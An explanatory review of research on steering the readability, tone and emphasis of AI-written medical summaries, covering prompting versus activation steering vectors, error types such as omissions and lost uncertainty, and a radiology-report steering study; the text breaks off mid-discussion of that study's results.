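# Risks of steering readability, tone and emphasis in AI-written medical summaries

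## What it means to steer a medical summary

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft medical summaries, including clinic letters, plain-language versions of a patient's record, and discharge summaries, which a hospital sends to the family doctor when a patient goes home. Some drafts come from an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and writes a note or letter from it.

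The same medical record can be summarized in very different ways. A heart specialist wants doses and measurements, while a patient may want short sentences and some reassurance. Steering means changing how a model writes when it generates a summary, without retraining it, and it can be done in two ways. In prompt-based control, someone gives the model written instructions along with the source text, such as to use everyday words. In activation steering, someone alters the numbers inside the model while it writes. It is still unclear whether either method can reliably change how easy a summary is to read, how warm or certain it sounds and what it puts first, without changing the medical content.

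### How a model writes, and where steering acts

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes how software uses these probabilities to write. The software first assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives. For a medical summary, this includes the instructions and the patient's record. The software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. These lists pass through the model's layers, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

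Suppose a draft so far reads "The nodule in your lung is". The model might give "likely" a probability of 0.4, "small" 0.2 and "benign" 0.1 (the figures are made up). If the software happens to pick "benign", the summary loses the doubt that "likely" would have expressed, and the model computes every later token from text that includes "benign". There is no separate stage for facts. The software picks the number before "mg" in the same way as it picks a kind word, so a change meant to affect style can, in principle, also change the dose.

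At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. According to course notes from Northeastern University, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network transforms the result, and the final layer converts the finished list into probabilities. Attention lets an instruction at the top of the prompt affect a word three paragraphs into the summary.

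Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, describe an IBM toolkit that sorts methods of control by where they act. Prompt-based control acts on the input: the text entering the model changes and the model stays as it was. Activation steering acts on the model's state. A piece of code changes the activations as they pass a chosen layer, and the effect ends when the code stops running. Usually the code adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the text towards a property such as simple language, multiplied by a steering strength, written λ. (Miehling and colleagues also count retraining as steering. The narrower sense above leaves it out.)

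Prompting resembles adding a steering vector because it changes the model's activations without changing its weights, the numbers set in training. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measures this change by running the model over the same response with and without the instruction, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. The size of the difference can vary from token to token, whereas a steering vector usually adds the same amount at every token it is applied to, whether that is the "5" in "5 mg" or the first word of the sentence.

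The steering methods people can use depend on their access to the model. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it. The maker of a proprietary model keeps the weights private, and users send text through an app or an API (a connection between programs) and get text back. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* that API users cannot steer with a model's activations because they have no access to them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has made an exception by offering interested developers a trial interface to some of Claude's internal features, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*. But a hospital that buys access to a commercial model can normally steer it only through the prompt. A doctor using a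 finished product may have even less control, because the product silently adds a system prompt, an opening text that sets the model's role and tone, before whatever the doctor types.

Running a model on the hospital's own machines removes only part of the obstacle to activation steering. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, does not let users read or change activations, though *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers a plug-in that does. Hospitals with open-weight models also may not try activation steering. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, chose such models for a German cancer centre because data-protection rules make it hard to use outside services with real patient data. They still controlled the writing with prompts, which they describe as typical of the constraints hospitals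 work under.

### Readability, tone and emphasis in one record

The following record is invented.

> New atrial fibrillation. Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started. No history of bleeding. CT chest: 7 mm lung nodule, likely benign. Repeat CT in 6 months.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Apixaban is a blood thinner that lowers that risk but makes patients bleed more easily. A nodule is a small spot on the scan. Most are harmless, but a few are early cancers, so it needs to be checked again in six months.

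Readability is how easy a text is to read, and people often estimate it as a school grade from the length of sentences and words. A model with an instruction to write simply might produce this:

> You have an uneven heartbeat. You now take a blood thinner called apixaban. A scan showed a small spot on your lung. It is probably harmless. You need another scan in six months.

Most patients would find this easier, and "probably" preserves the doubt about the nodule, but the dose is missing. A patient cannot tell from this text whether to take one tablet a day or two. A readability score would not detect the omission because, as Pakull and colleagues point out, such formulas use only features of the text like sentence and word length.

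Tone is the attitude a text conveys, which in a medical summary mostly means its warmth and its degree of certainty. With an instruction to reassure, the lines about the scan might become:

> The good news is that the spot on your lung is benign. We will take another picture in six months, just to be safe.

This version omits "likely" and makes the repeat scan sound optional. A summary can be warm without either change, as in "The spot is probably harmless, and we will check it again in six months to make sure."

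Emphasis covers what a summary includes, puts first, dwells on or plays down. A version for the family doctor could keep every item in the record and still go wrong:

> New atrial fibrillation, no history of bleeding. We started apixaban 5 mg twice daily. CT chest also showed a 7 mm lung nodule, likely benign (repeat CT in 6 months).

The one task that someone still has to arrange now appears in brackets at the end. A careful reader will find it in a four-line summary, but a busy reader may miss it below the blood results in a three-page one. Someone who checked the summary against the record, fact by fact, would find nothing missing.

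*Towards Conditioning Clinical Text Generation for User Control* (Koraş, Bahnan and colleagues, 2025) separates content, the clinically relevant information, from style, which includes tone, layout, abbreviations, jargon and intended audience. This is a sensible way to build software because a hospital can set its house style once and apply it to every document. In the invented record, though, the distinction is less clear. The word "likely" affects the tone but is also part of the finding, and the order of the sentences, which looks like a layout choice, may determine whether anyone books the scan.

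### Names for the errors

The definitions in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) cover most of what can go wrong. An error is an inaccuracy if the correct value appears in the source, and a hallucination if the source has no such value. The list below applies these definitions to the invented record and adds two errors that style changes make likely.

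| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The summary contradicts the record | "Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" |
| Hallucination | The record does not support the statement | "You have an appointment at the lung clinic next month" |
| Omission | A clinically relevant fact is missing | No mention of the repeat CT |
| Lost negation | A "no" or "not" disappears | "History of bleeding" |
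| Lost uncertainty | A doubtful finding becomes a definite one | "The nodule is benign" |

Strictly speaking, the last two are inaccuracies. Williams and colleagues classified a lost negation as an inaccuracy when a summary reported a negative bedside examination as positive. The two deserve separate names because each can come from dropping one short word, of the sort that shortening and simplifying tend to remove, and because the resulting sentence still reads well. Losing the "no" in this record would matter a good deal, since a doctor considers past bleeding before prescribing a blood thinner.

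Studies use different labels for similar errors. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, which covers summaries for newborns in intensive care, uses "contradiction" and "unsupported assertion" for roughly what Williams and colleagues call inaccuracy and hallucination.

Hallucination is also harder to define in texts for patients. A strict definition would count "Atrial fibrillation is an uneven heartbeat" as a hallucination because it appears nowhere in the record, yet a patient needs that explanation. Pakull and colleagues therefore give every error a scope, which is internal if it concerns the patient's own record and external if it concerns general medical knowledge. An added explanation counts as an external error only if it is wrong or irrelevant. A missing explanation can also count as an error.

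Whether a missing fact counts as an omission depends on a judgement about what matters. The scheme in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) makes that judgement explicit with three sets: the facts in the source, the facts in the generated text, and the facts that are important for the purpose at hand. Leaving out a source fact is an omission only if the fact is in the important set; otherwise it is ordinary summarising. For example, the doctor who compares the next scan with this one needs the nodule's size, 7 mm, but the patient may not. Williams and colleagues let the reviewing doctors decide what was relevant, whereas *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts only missing information that was "necessary for safe and effective patient care". Two teams could therefore read the same summary and report different numbers of omissions.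 An omission can be as serious as an invented fact. The review *Large language models in healthcare* gives the case of a missing contraindication, a reason why a patient must not have a certain drug.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) defines a "hedge" as an expression that weakens the certainty of a statement, such as "likely". A summary can make a statement sound more or less certain than its source does, which *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) calls certainty distortion. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for diagnostic uncertainty in clinical text, distinguishes between turning a hedge into a flat assertion, partially shifting the certainty, and over-hedging. For the nodule, these might be "benign", "almost certainly benign" and "of uncertain nature, cancer possible", the last of which could frighten a patient needlessly.

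### Five tests of dependable control

Dependable control means control that passes all five of these tests.

1. The property moves as asked, in the right direction and by about the right amount. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, call a failure of amount miscalibration, and they measure it by placing texts on scales from 0 to 1. Say a summary starts at 0.8 for reading difficulty and 0.6 for formality, and the request is to bring difficulty down to 0.4 and leave formality alone. The rewrite lands at 0.5 and 0.3. Difficulty fell by 0.3 of the 0.4 requested, so the miscalibration is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25.

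2. Facts, doses, negations and uncertainty survive. In the same example formality fell by 0.3 although nobody asked for it, which is an off-target effect. Chang and colleagues express such effects as a share of the total movement. The text moved 0.3 on each scale, about 0.42 in a straight line, so the share is 0.3 divided by 0.42, or roughly 0.71. Their scales cover features a program can count, such as formality and length. No such scale covers the dose of apixaban or the word "likely", and to test for those somebody has to compare the summary with the record.

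3. Both results hold for individual patients as well as on average. Suppose an instruction brings 100 summaries down from a twelfth-grade to a seventh-grade reading level on average, and 97 of them keep every dose. The averages look excellent, and three people go home without knowing how much to take. An average reading level can also hide a mixture of summaries that are still too hard and others so simple that little is left in them.

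4. They hold after a change of model, specialty or prompt wording. A steering vector belongs to the model it came from, and Ko and colleagues describe the settings file for their plug-in as specific to one model and one task. A prompt is easier to carry over, since any model accepts text, but nothing guarantees that the same words have the same effect on the next version. A hospital using a commercial service may not choose when that version arrives. Specialties differ as well: an instruction tried out on heart clinic letters may never have met a radiologist's "cannot exclude".

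5. Someone notices the failures before they do harm. That someone is usually the clinician who signs the draft, and sometimes the patient. Some errors are easy to catch, such as a dose that no pharmacy supplies. "The nodule is benign" is a good sentence with nothing odd about it, and only a reader who goes back to the scan report will see that a word has gone. An omission is harder still, because the page offers no wrong word to stop at.

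## Steering vectors tested on ordinary summaries

Researchers first tested steering vectors mostly on multiple-choice questions, where a vector only has to shift the model from one answer to another. Summaries are harder to steer because the vector acts throughout the text and many of the tokens carry facts. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, and compared steering with ordinary prompts. They tried to control topic, toxicity, sentiment and readability. None of the material was medical, but sentiment and readability are close to what a hospital would want to adjust.

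### Building a steering vector

Braun and colleagues started with pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property. For readability, they had a language model invent a short article and summarize it twice, once in plain words and once in sophisticated ones. For sentiment, each pair was a positive and a negative sentence on the same subject. They used 100 pairs per vector, except for topics, where they contrasted one topic's description with those of 49 others.

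They then ran the model over each text and recorded its activation at the last token, at a chosen layer. The steering vector s is the average difference between the two sides:

s = (1/N) · Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Here N is the number of pairs, xᵢ⁺ is the text in pair i that has the property, xᵢ⁻ is its opposite, and a(x) is the activation at the last token of x. The vector s is usually called a difference-of-means vector, because subtracting one side's average activation from the other's gives the same result. While the model writes a summary, the software replaces each activation a at that layer with a + λs. A negative λ pushes the text in the opposite direction.

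Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two for simplicity. If one pair of texts produces the activations (3, 2) for the simple text and (1, 1) for the complex one, and another pair produces (4, 1) and (2, 2), subtracting complex from simple gives (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average of these differences, (2, 0), is the steering vector for simple language. If the model's activation at some token in a summary is (1, 3), steering with a strength of 1 changes it to (3, 3), and a strength of 2 changes it to (5, 3).

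At λ = 5 the activation becomes (11, 3). The first number never went above 4 in the example texts, so the later layers receive an activation unlike any those texts produced. Braun and colleagues suspect that this is why strong steering damages the writing.

The researchers tried the method on thirteen open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models had from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (weights), and the steering strengths ranged from −5 to 5. The models summarized each chat in one sentence, each news article in three and each scientific paper in ten, usually for 250 texts per setting. To test prompting, the researchers left the activations alone and added a phrase such as "using simple and easy to understand language" to the summary request.

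### Results in a small model

The following averages are for news article summaries written by a one-billion-parameter Llama model. "Prompted" means the prompt asked for a positive or a simple summary.

| Setting | Sentiment | Readability, combined score | School grade alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 ± 0.5 | 6.00 ± 2.7 | 12.58 ± 5.2 |
| Prompted | 0.27 ± 0.4 | 5.00 ± 2.1 | 10.35 ± 4.0 |
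| Steered, λ = 1 | 0.20 ± 0.5 | 4.94 ± 2.8 | 10.24 ± 5.6 |
| Steered, λ = 2 | 0.79 ± 0.1 | 5.40 ± 5.7 | 11.10 ± 10.9 |

Sentiment scores range from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Asking for a positive summary raised the average from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering at λ = 1 raised it slightly less, while λ = 2 raised it to 0.79. The spread also shrank from 0.5 to 0.1, so almost every summary was positive regardless of what the article reported.

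Readability is harder to interpret because the combined score averages two measures that run in opposite directions. One rises as a text gets easier, while the other, an estimate of the American school grade, falls. It makes more sense to look at the grade alone. The prompt and steering at λ = 1 each lowered it by a little over two grades. Doubling the steering strength made the summaries harder to read again, and the spread in their grades was more than twice that of the neutral summaries.

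Braun and colleagues do not define the figures after the ± sign. A value of 10.9 looks too large for a standard deviation on a scale of 18 grades, so these may be variances. If so, the standard deviation grew from about 2.3 to 3.3 grades. Either way, someone who doubled the strength to get simpler summaries would have got harder ones on average, and the difficulty of any single summary would have been less predictable. The prompt lowered the average grade and narrowed the spread.

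Prompting did better than steering at making summaries more complex. Asking for complex language raised the reading grade to 15.2, against 14.3 for steering at λ = −2.

### Invented facts, then repetition

Braun and colleagues found that summaries break down in two stages as the steering strength rises. At first, the model invents facts that fit the requested tone. One news article was about Finnair's flights over Ukraine after Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was lost there. Without steering, the one-billion-parameter model wrote that people had criticized Finnair and that the airline had backtracked on its claims. With positive steering at λ = 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The steered summary also says that the airline did not fly over Ukraine and, a few lines later, that it has continued to do so.

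To measure this, the researchers had people check 25 summaries of news articles in each setting and count the contradictions with the source.

| Model and steered property | λ = −1.5 | λ = 0 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Sentiment steering produced more contradictions than readability steering in both models. Braun and colleagues suggest that this is because sentiment is part of the content. A model can make a report of a plane crash easier to read without changing the facts, because almost any event can be described in simple words. To make the same report cheerful, it has to play down the crash or add some good news. A model steered towards a positive tone has the same problem when it summarises a worrying scan. Warmth also causes accuracy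 problems of its own.

With only 25 summaries per setting, the difference between one contradiction and four could easily be chance, and most of the evidence of harm comes from the smaller model. The researchers call these errors hallucinations, but a contradiction is closer to what Williams and colleagues call an inaccuracy. Counting contradictions would miss omissions and invented details that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

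It could also miss lost uncertainty. One of the articles reported a warning from the president of the World Bank that the United States would cause an economic disaster within days unless politicians raised the debt limit. Braun and colleagues had a three-billion-parameter model summarize it in complex language, using both a prompt and steering at λ = −1. The summary opens with the claim that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity", which drops the condition and presents the warning as fact. In the simple version, the disaster is only "a big economic problem". The researchers present these summaries as a success because they keep the core of the story, which is fair for news. In a summary of a scan, the same kind of change could turn a possible cancer into a definite one.

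The second stage is repetition. It is clearest when steering for toxicity, which the models' safety training works against. At λ = 1.5 the smallest Llama model wrote "The article is a joke" twice in a row, and at λ = 5 it repeated one swear word over and over. Steering the same model hard away from toxicity produced mostly the word "and".

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5 mini, rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. The simplicity ratings indicate that these summaries were steered for readability.

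| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Steering at λ = 0.5 produced the full gain in simplicity. Tripling the strength to 1.5 made the summaries no simpler, and faithfulness fell from 0.91 to 0.84. The useful range is therefore narrow, at least for this vector. Average scores within that range look reassuring, but a few summaries could still be badly wrong.

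### Prompting, steering, or both

Braun and colleagues found that steering generally gave stronger control than prompting in small models, while the two were about equal in larger ones. Both methods improved with size, but prompting improved more, probably because larger models follow instructions better. For example, prompting for a particular topic had no real effect on the one-billion-parameter Llama model but worked on the three- and eight-billion-parameter versions. Larger models also stayed coherent and faithful at steering strengths that wrecked the output of smaller ones.

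The main argument for prompting is that it hardly affected the quality of the text. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from automated metrics, such as how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. The human check for contradictions covered steered and unsteered summaries but not prompted ones, so nobody counted how many contradictions a prompt for optimism produces. Such a prompt could plausibly also lead a model to invent good news.

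Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control. With a twelve-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prompt plus steering at λ = 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to reach the same level. The lower strength is an advantage because the damage grows with strength, but adding a prompt can make the damage worse at any given strength, especially above 1. Braun and colleagues conclude that the combination offers the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths. Here too, they relied on automated metrics and did not count contradictions.

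They also tried conditional steering, in which the software skips tokens that don't seem to need steering. It draws a line through the average activation of the complex example texts and the average activation of the simple ones, then finds where the current token's activation falls along that line. If the activation is already beyond the simple average, the software doesn't change it. In the two-number example, the simple texts average 3.5 on the first number, so the software would steer a token at 3 and skip one at 4.

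On a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the control, more so for readability than for sentiment. In medical text, the rule should reduce damage overall, but it depends only on how simple an activation appears to be, so it gives no special protection to a token in the middle of a dose.

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English texts, chose layers by rule of thumb and tested one way of building vectors, and that automated metrics can miss subtle factual errors. They found that steering one property had little effect on the others until the text began to break down, except that steering toxicity made the sentiment more negative. However, none of these properties is a clinical finding, and a style vector may well change the findings in a radiology report. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Since prompting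 caught up with steering as the models grew, the case for steering is probably weaker today than the small-model figures suggest.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Almost all of these results are averages, and some letters can become harder to read even when the average improves. Suppose a steering vector makes letters easier by one school grade on average, with a standard deviation of one grade, and the changes follow a normal distribution. A letter gets harder if its change falls more than one standard deviation below the average, so about 16 of every 100 patients would receive a letter that is harder to read than the unsteered version. With a standard deviation of two grades, about 31 would. The hospital would see an average improvement of one grade in both cases.

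Daniel Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that reversals like these happen. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), describes and extends their work. Tan and colleagues gave two chat models questions with two possible answers and measured how far a steering vector shifted the model's preference towards the intended one. For a significant portion of the questions, the preference moved the other way, partly because the models favoured certain answers, such as "A" over "B", regardless of the question. The vectors also had weaker effects when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt, so a vector developed for one hospital department may work less well in another.

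Braun repeated the test on 36 behaviours with Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. He built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new questions. About a third of the answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. He then tried to improve the vectors by adding instructions or worked examples to the training pairs. Across seven versions, between 29% and 43% of the answers still moved the wrong way. He concludes that the main cause is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training pairs are unlikely to fix it.

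Two measurements helped to predict which behaviours would be unreliable. One is how closely the training pairs agree on a direction. This can be measured with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the example above, the differences were (2, 1) and (2, −1), and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with their average, the vector (2, 0). If the differences were (2, 3) and (2, −3), the vector would still be (2, 0), but the similarity would drop to about 0.55 and the vector would describe both pairs poorly. Braun found that behaviours with high agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals.

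The other measurement is how well the vector separates the two kinds of example text. Braun placed the activations along the vector, scaled so that one group averaged 1 and the other −1, and divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is 2 divided by 0.5, or 4, and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, the result is 1, and with normal distributions about 31% of the simple texts would fall on the complex side of the midpoint. Vectors that separated the groups well were also more reliable.

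A hospital could compute both numbers before generating any summaries and discard a bad vector. But the numbers describe the vector as a whole, so the hospital couldn't use them to predict which patient's letter will come out wrong. The evidence is also correlational and comes from one model answering two-choice questions. A summary involves many steered tokens, and their errors might partly cancel out or build up. Braun and colleagues did not report how many of their summaries moved the wrong way, so the rate for real summaries is unknown.

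### Thirty-six writing styles

A steering vector also has to work on texts unlike the ones used to build it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested this with 36 styles from PLUME, a benchmark of writing preferences. The researchers built their vectors from answers to everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, then used them to steer two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, as they wrote summaries and emails. For each style, they searched for the layer and strength that produced the style most strongly while keeping the text coherent.

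Some styles worked well in both models on the everyday questions, including formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and step-by-step structure. Others barely appeared or ruined the text. Subbiah and colleagues observe that the successful styles tend to affect the whole text and to resemble how the models already write. Question-and-answer format and conditional expressions (sentences with "if" and "then") were among the ten least effective styles in both models. The poor result for conditionals matters for medical use, because a patient on a blood thinner needs sentences like "if you notice any bleeding, call us".

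Many styles weakened when the researchers applied the vectors to the new tasks, more of them in summaries than in emails. Second-person writing and headings, which a letter to a patient usually needs, both transferred poorly. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that adding a personal style may be unnatural for a model because summaries are normally impersonal. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, since they used a different language-model judge and scale for the new tasks.

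Steering worked less well when vectors were combined. With two at once, style scores fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model and the method of combination. Some methods kept the text coherent but let one style dominate, while others kept more of the styles but produced partly incoherent text. A request for a letter that is simple, warm, short and addressed to "you" involves four properties. With four vectors, most methods produced no sign of the requested styles or even moved the text away from them.

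Subbiah and colleagues did not compare steering with prompting, so their results don't show which is better. They scored coherence and style but did not check facts, so a summary that dropped the word "likely" could still score well.

### Newer steering methods against prompting

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) tried to fix the weaknesses of the basic method. They rewrote texts in the style of a particular author, using separate vectors for features such as tone, structure and perspective. These vectors shared a large part but conflicted in the rest, so simply averaging them cancelled some of the style. This may help explain the losses that Subbiah and colleagues saw. Tran and colleagues instead gave more weight to the parts of each vector that were strong and consistent with the others.

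Their steering did better than prompting on these tasks. A plain request to imitate an author scored well, but only because the model copied the author's words. More elaborate prompts avoided the copying but matched the style less closely. However, the models had only three and four billion parameters, and Braun and colleagues also found that steering was strongest in small models.

Tran and colleagues also choose a new strength for every text, because a fixed one can be too weak for some inputs and ruin the output for others. Their software raises the strength until the output starts repeating itself or fails to end, then lowers it and makes finer adjustments. It also penalizes outputs that stray too far from the unsteered model's output. This is a sensible way to avoid gibberish, but the summaries in *Beyond Multiple Choice* began to contain invented facts before they began to repeat. A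 search that relies on repetition to detect failure could therefore settle on a strength where the text reads well but the facts are already wrong. The search also wouldn't help when a vector points the wrong way for a particular input, because raising the strength only makes that output worse.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask whether the software needs to steer the whole text. A prompt comes only at the beginning but affects everything after it, so they steer only a short stretch starting at the prompt's last token, sometimes just that token. Later tokens can still draw on the altered activation, and the first few words influence the rest.

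Zhu and Zhu support the idea with a mathematical result about attention. Within a single part of one layer, with everything else held fixed, a suitable change to one existing token can have the same effect as adding one token to the prompt. The match is exact for some later activations, and for the rest the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that group. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model, and in their experiments the match generally got worse as they added more prompt tokens or steered more positions.

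In tests on four models and five tasks, brief steering, applied only to the opening of the output, often kept much of the control of continuous steering and did less harm to the model's general abilities. Its balance of control and general ability was competitive with prompting and sometimes better. The method is attractive for medical summaries because it doesn't act directly on the activation at the "5" in "5 mg" when the dose comes after the opening. But a model can keep its general abilities and still get a dose wrong. Steering the opening can also affect later facts, as the word "benign" would if it appeared early in the summary.

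Heyman and Vandeputte used their measurements of how a prompt changes activations to build a steering method that imitates prompting. It estimates from each token's activation how strongly to steer at that token, and hardly steers some tokens at all. The method beat existing forms of steering and compared favourably with prompting at giving a model a persona and on AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to work a given concept into their text. Prompting stayed ahead on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. The method can vary the strength of steering but only along one direction, and complex instructions need more than one.

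Requests for medical summaries tend to combine several requirements. A hospital might ask a model to write for a patient, keep every dose, preserve words like "likely" and put the repeat scan first. A steering vector can push the model towards simple language, but the other three requirements depend on what the particular record contains. The vector is a fixed list of numbers made from other texts, so it contains no information about that record.

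## Activation steering of radiology reports

Experiments on models that write chest X-ray reports are the closest thing to a medical test of style steering. These models take an image, sometimes with a few lines about the patient, and generate the report a radiologist would otherwise write. This differs from summarizing a record because the findings have to come from the image. But the output is medical prose in which one short word can determine the diagnosis, and some of the experiments try to remove a habit of phrasing without changing the diagnosis.

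### Comparisons with scans that do not exist

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with the previous one, so their reports often include phrases like "no interval change" (nothing has changed since the last scan). *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports, which found that over 76% of the reports in the training data mention earlier exams. A model trained on these reports may write "no interval change" about a patient's first X-ray. Such errors can delay treatment if the report wrongly calls a condition stable, or lead to an unnecessary procedure if it wrongly says the condition has worsened.

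Deleting the comparisons from the training reports and retraining the model reduces the errors, but it is expensive, and the retrained model can no longer describe real changes from an earlier scan. Steering avoids both problems in principle, since a hospital could switch it on for first X-rays and off for the rest.

Comparison words such as "unchanged" and "worsening" also describe the patient, and they tend to occur alongside particular findings. A steering vector made from reports with and without comparisons will therefore contain some clinical content as well as the phrasing. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and warn that subtracting such a vector could turn "pneumonia" into "normal".

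Suppose a model's activation is (5, 2), where the first number represents comparison phrasing and the second represents pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Steering with the vector (0.8, 0.6) and λ = −5 changes the activation to (1, −1). This removes most of the signal for comparison phrasing, but also all of the signal for effusion.

If we know which direction represents effusion, here (0, 1), we can fix the vector by projection. The part of (0.8, 0.6) along that direction is (0, 0.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, 0), which is orthogonal to the effusion direction. The same steering now gives (1, 2), which preserves the effusion.

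### Building an orthogonalized vector

Li and colleagues build their vector in six steps.

1. They pair each original report with a cleaned version of the same report that has no comparisons. Their pipeline produced 84,631 pairs, and they built the vectors from a curated set of 5,000.
2. They run the model over both versions, record the activations at the last token in every layer, and subtract one set from the other.
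3. A language model splits the reports into single findings and sorts them by meaning, into classes such as improved, worsened, unchanged and device-related.
4. For each class, they compute the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most.
5. They apply QR decomposition to these class directions. It keeps the first one, removes from the second whatever lies along the first, removes from the third whatever lies along the first two, and so on, scaling each result to length 1.
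6. They average the results, scale the average to length 1, and add it to the activations with a negative λ. In most versions they also rescale each steered activation to its original length, so that only its direction changes.

The argument for averaging across the classes is that it should cancel the clinical content, which differs between them, and keep the comparison style, which they share.

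The algorithm as written doesn't guarantee that the resulting vector is "semantic-free" and orthogonal to the clinical findings, as Li and colleagues describe it. QR decomposition makes the class directions orthogonal to one another, but the calculation includes no direction for effusion, pneumonia or any other finding, so it can't project those findings out.

The two-number example shows how much can go wrong. The table gives two possible pairs of class directions. As before, the first number is for comparison phrasing and the second is for effusion.

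| Class directions | After QR | Average after QR | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) | (0.7, −0.1) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) |

In the first row, the clinical parts are opposite, as the argument assumes. The final vector has almost no clinical content, although a plain average would have had none. In the second row, both classes lean towards effusion, and the final vector points almost entirely towards effusion. QR removes from the second direction whatever it shares with the first, including the comparison style that the method is supposed to isolate.

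The result also depends on the order of the classes. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the direction for "worsened" might point towards comparisons and the one for "improved" away from them. The published algorithm does not align these directions before averaging them. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the outcome may be much milder than in the second row. Only an experiment can show whether the vector leaves the clinical content unchanged.

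### Results on three models

The main experiment used BiomedGPT, a medical image-and-text model, on 1,000 test cases from MIMIC-CXR. The hallucination score comes from a classifier that estimates how likely a report is to mention an earlier exam. The share of comparison words is counted using a word list. To check the clinical content, a program extracts 14 labels, such as pneumonia or effusion, from each report and compares them with the labels in the radiologist's report. The F1 score for this comparison combines the share of extracted labels that are right with the share of true labels found, and a perfect score is 1.

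| BiomedGPT | Hallucination score | Comparison words | Clinical-label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.2373 | 0.0081 | 0.2242 |
| Simple vector, first token only | 0.2354 | 0.0080 | 0.1720 |
| Orthogonalized vector, first token only | 0.2350 | 0.0087 | 0.2913 |
| Orthogonalized vector, all layers | 0.2311 | 0.0046 | 0.3153 |
| Orthogonalized vector, attention outputs | 0.1889 | 0.0079 | 0.3208 |
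| Orthogonalized vector as an extra token, λ = 0 | 0.2373 | 0.0081 | 0.2950 |

Li and colleagues built a simple vector from all the differences without sorting them. It hardly reduced hallucinations and made the clinical labels worse, which supports their point about entanglement. Their proposed vector worked best at the attention outputs, where it lowered the hallucination score by a fifth and raised F1 from 0.2242 to 0.3208.

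Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile with this success. In the best setting, the share of comparison words barely changed. The number of sentences with comparisons fell by about a quarter, from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, but both measures use a word list that includes "more", "less" and "chronic", which a radiologist can use without an earlier scan.

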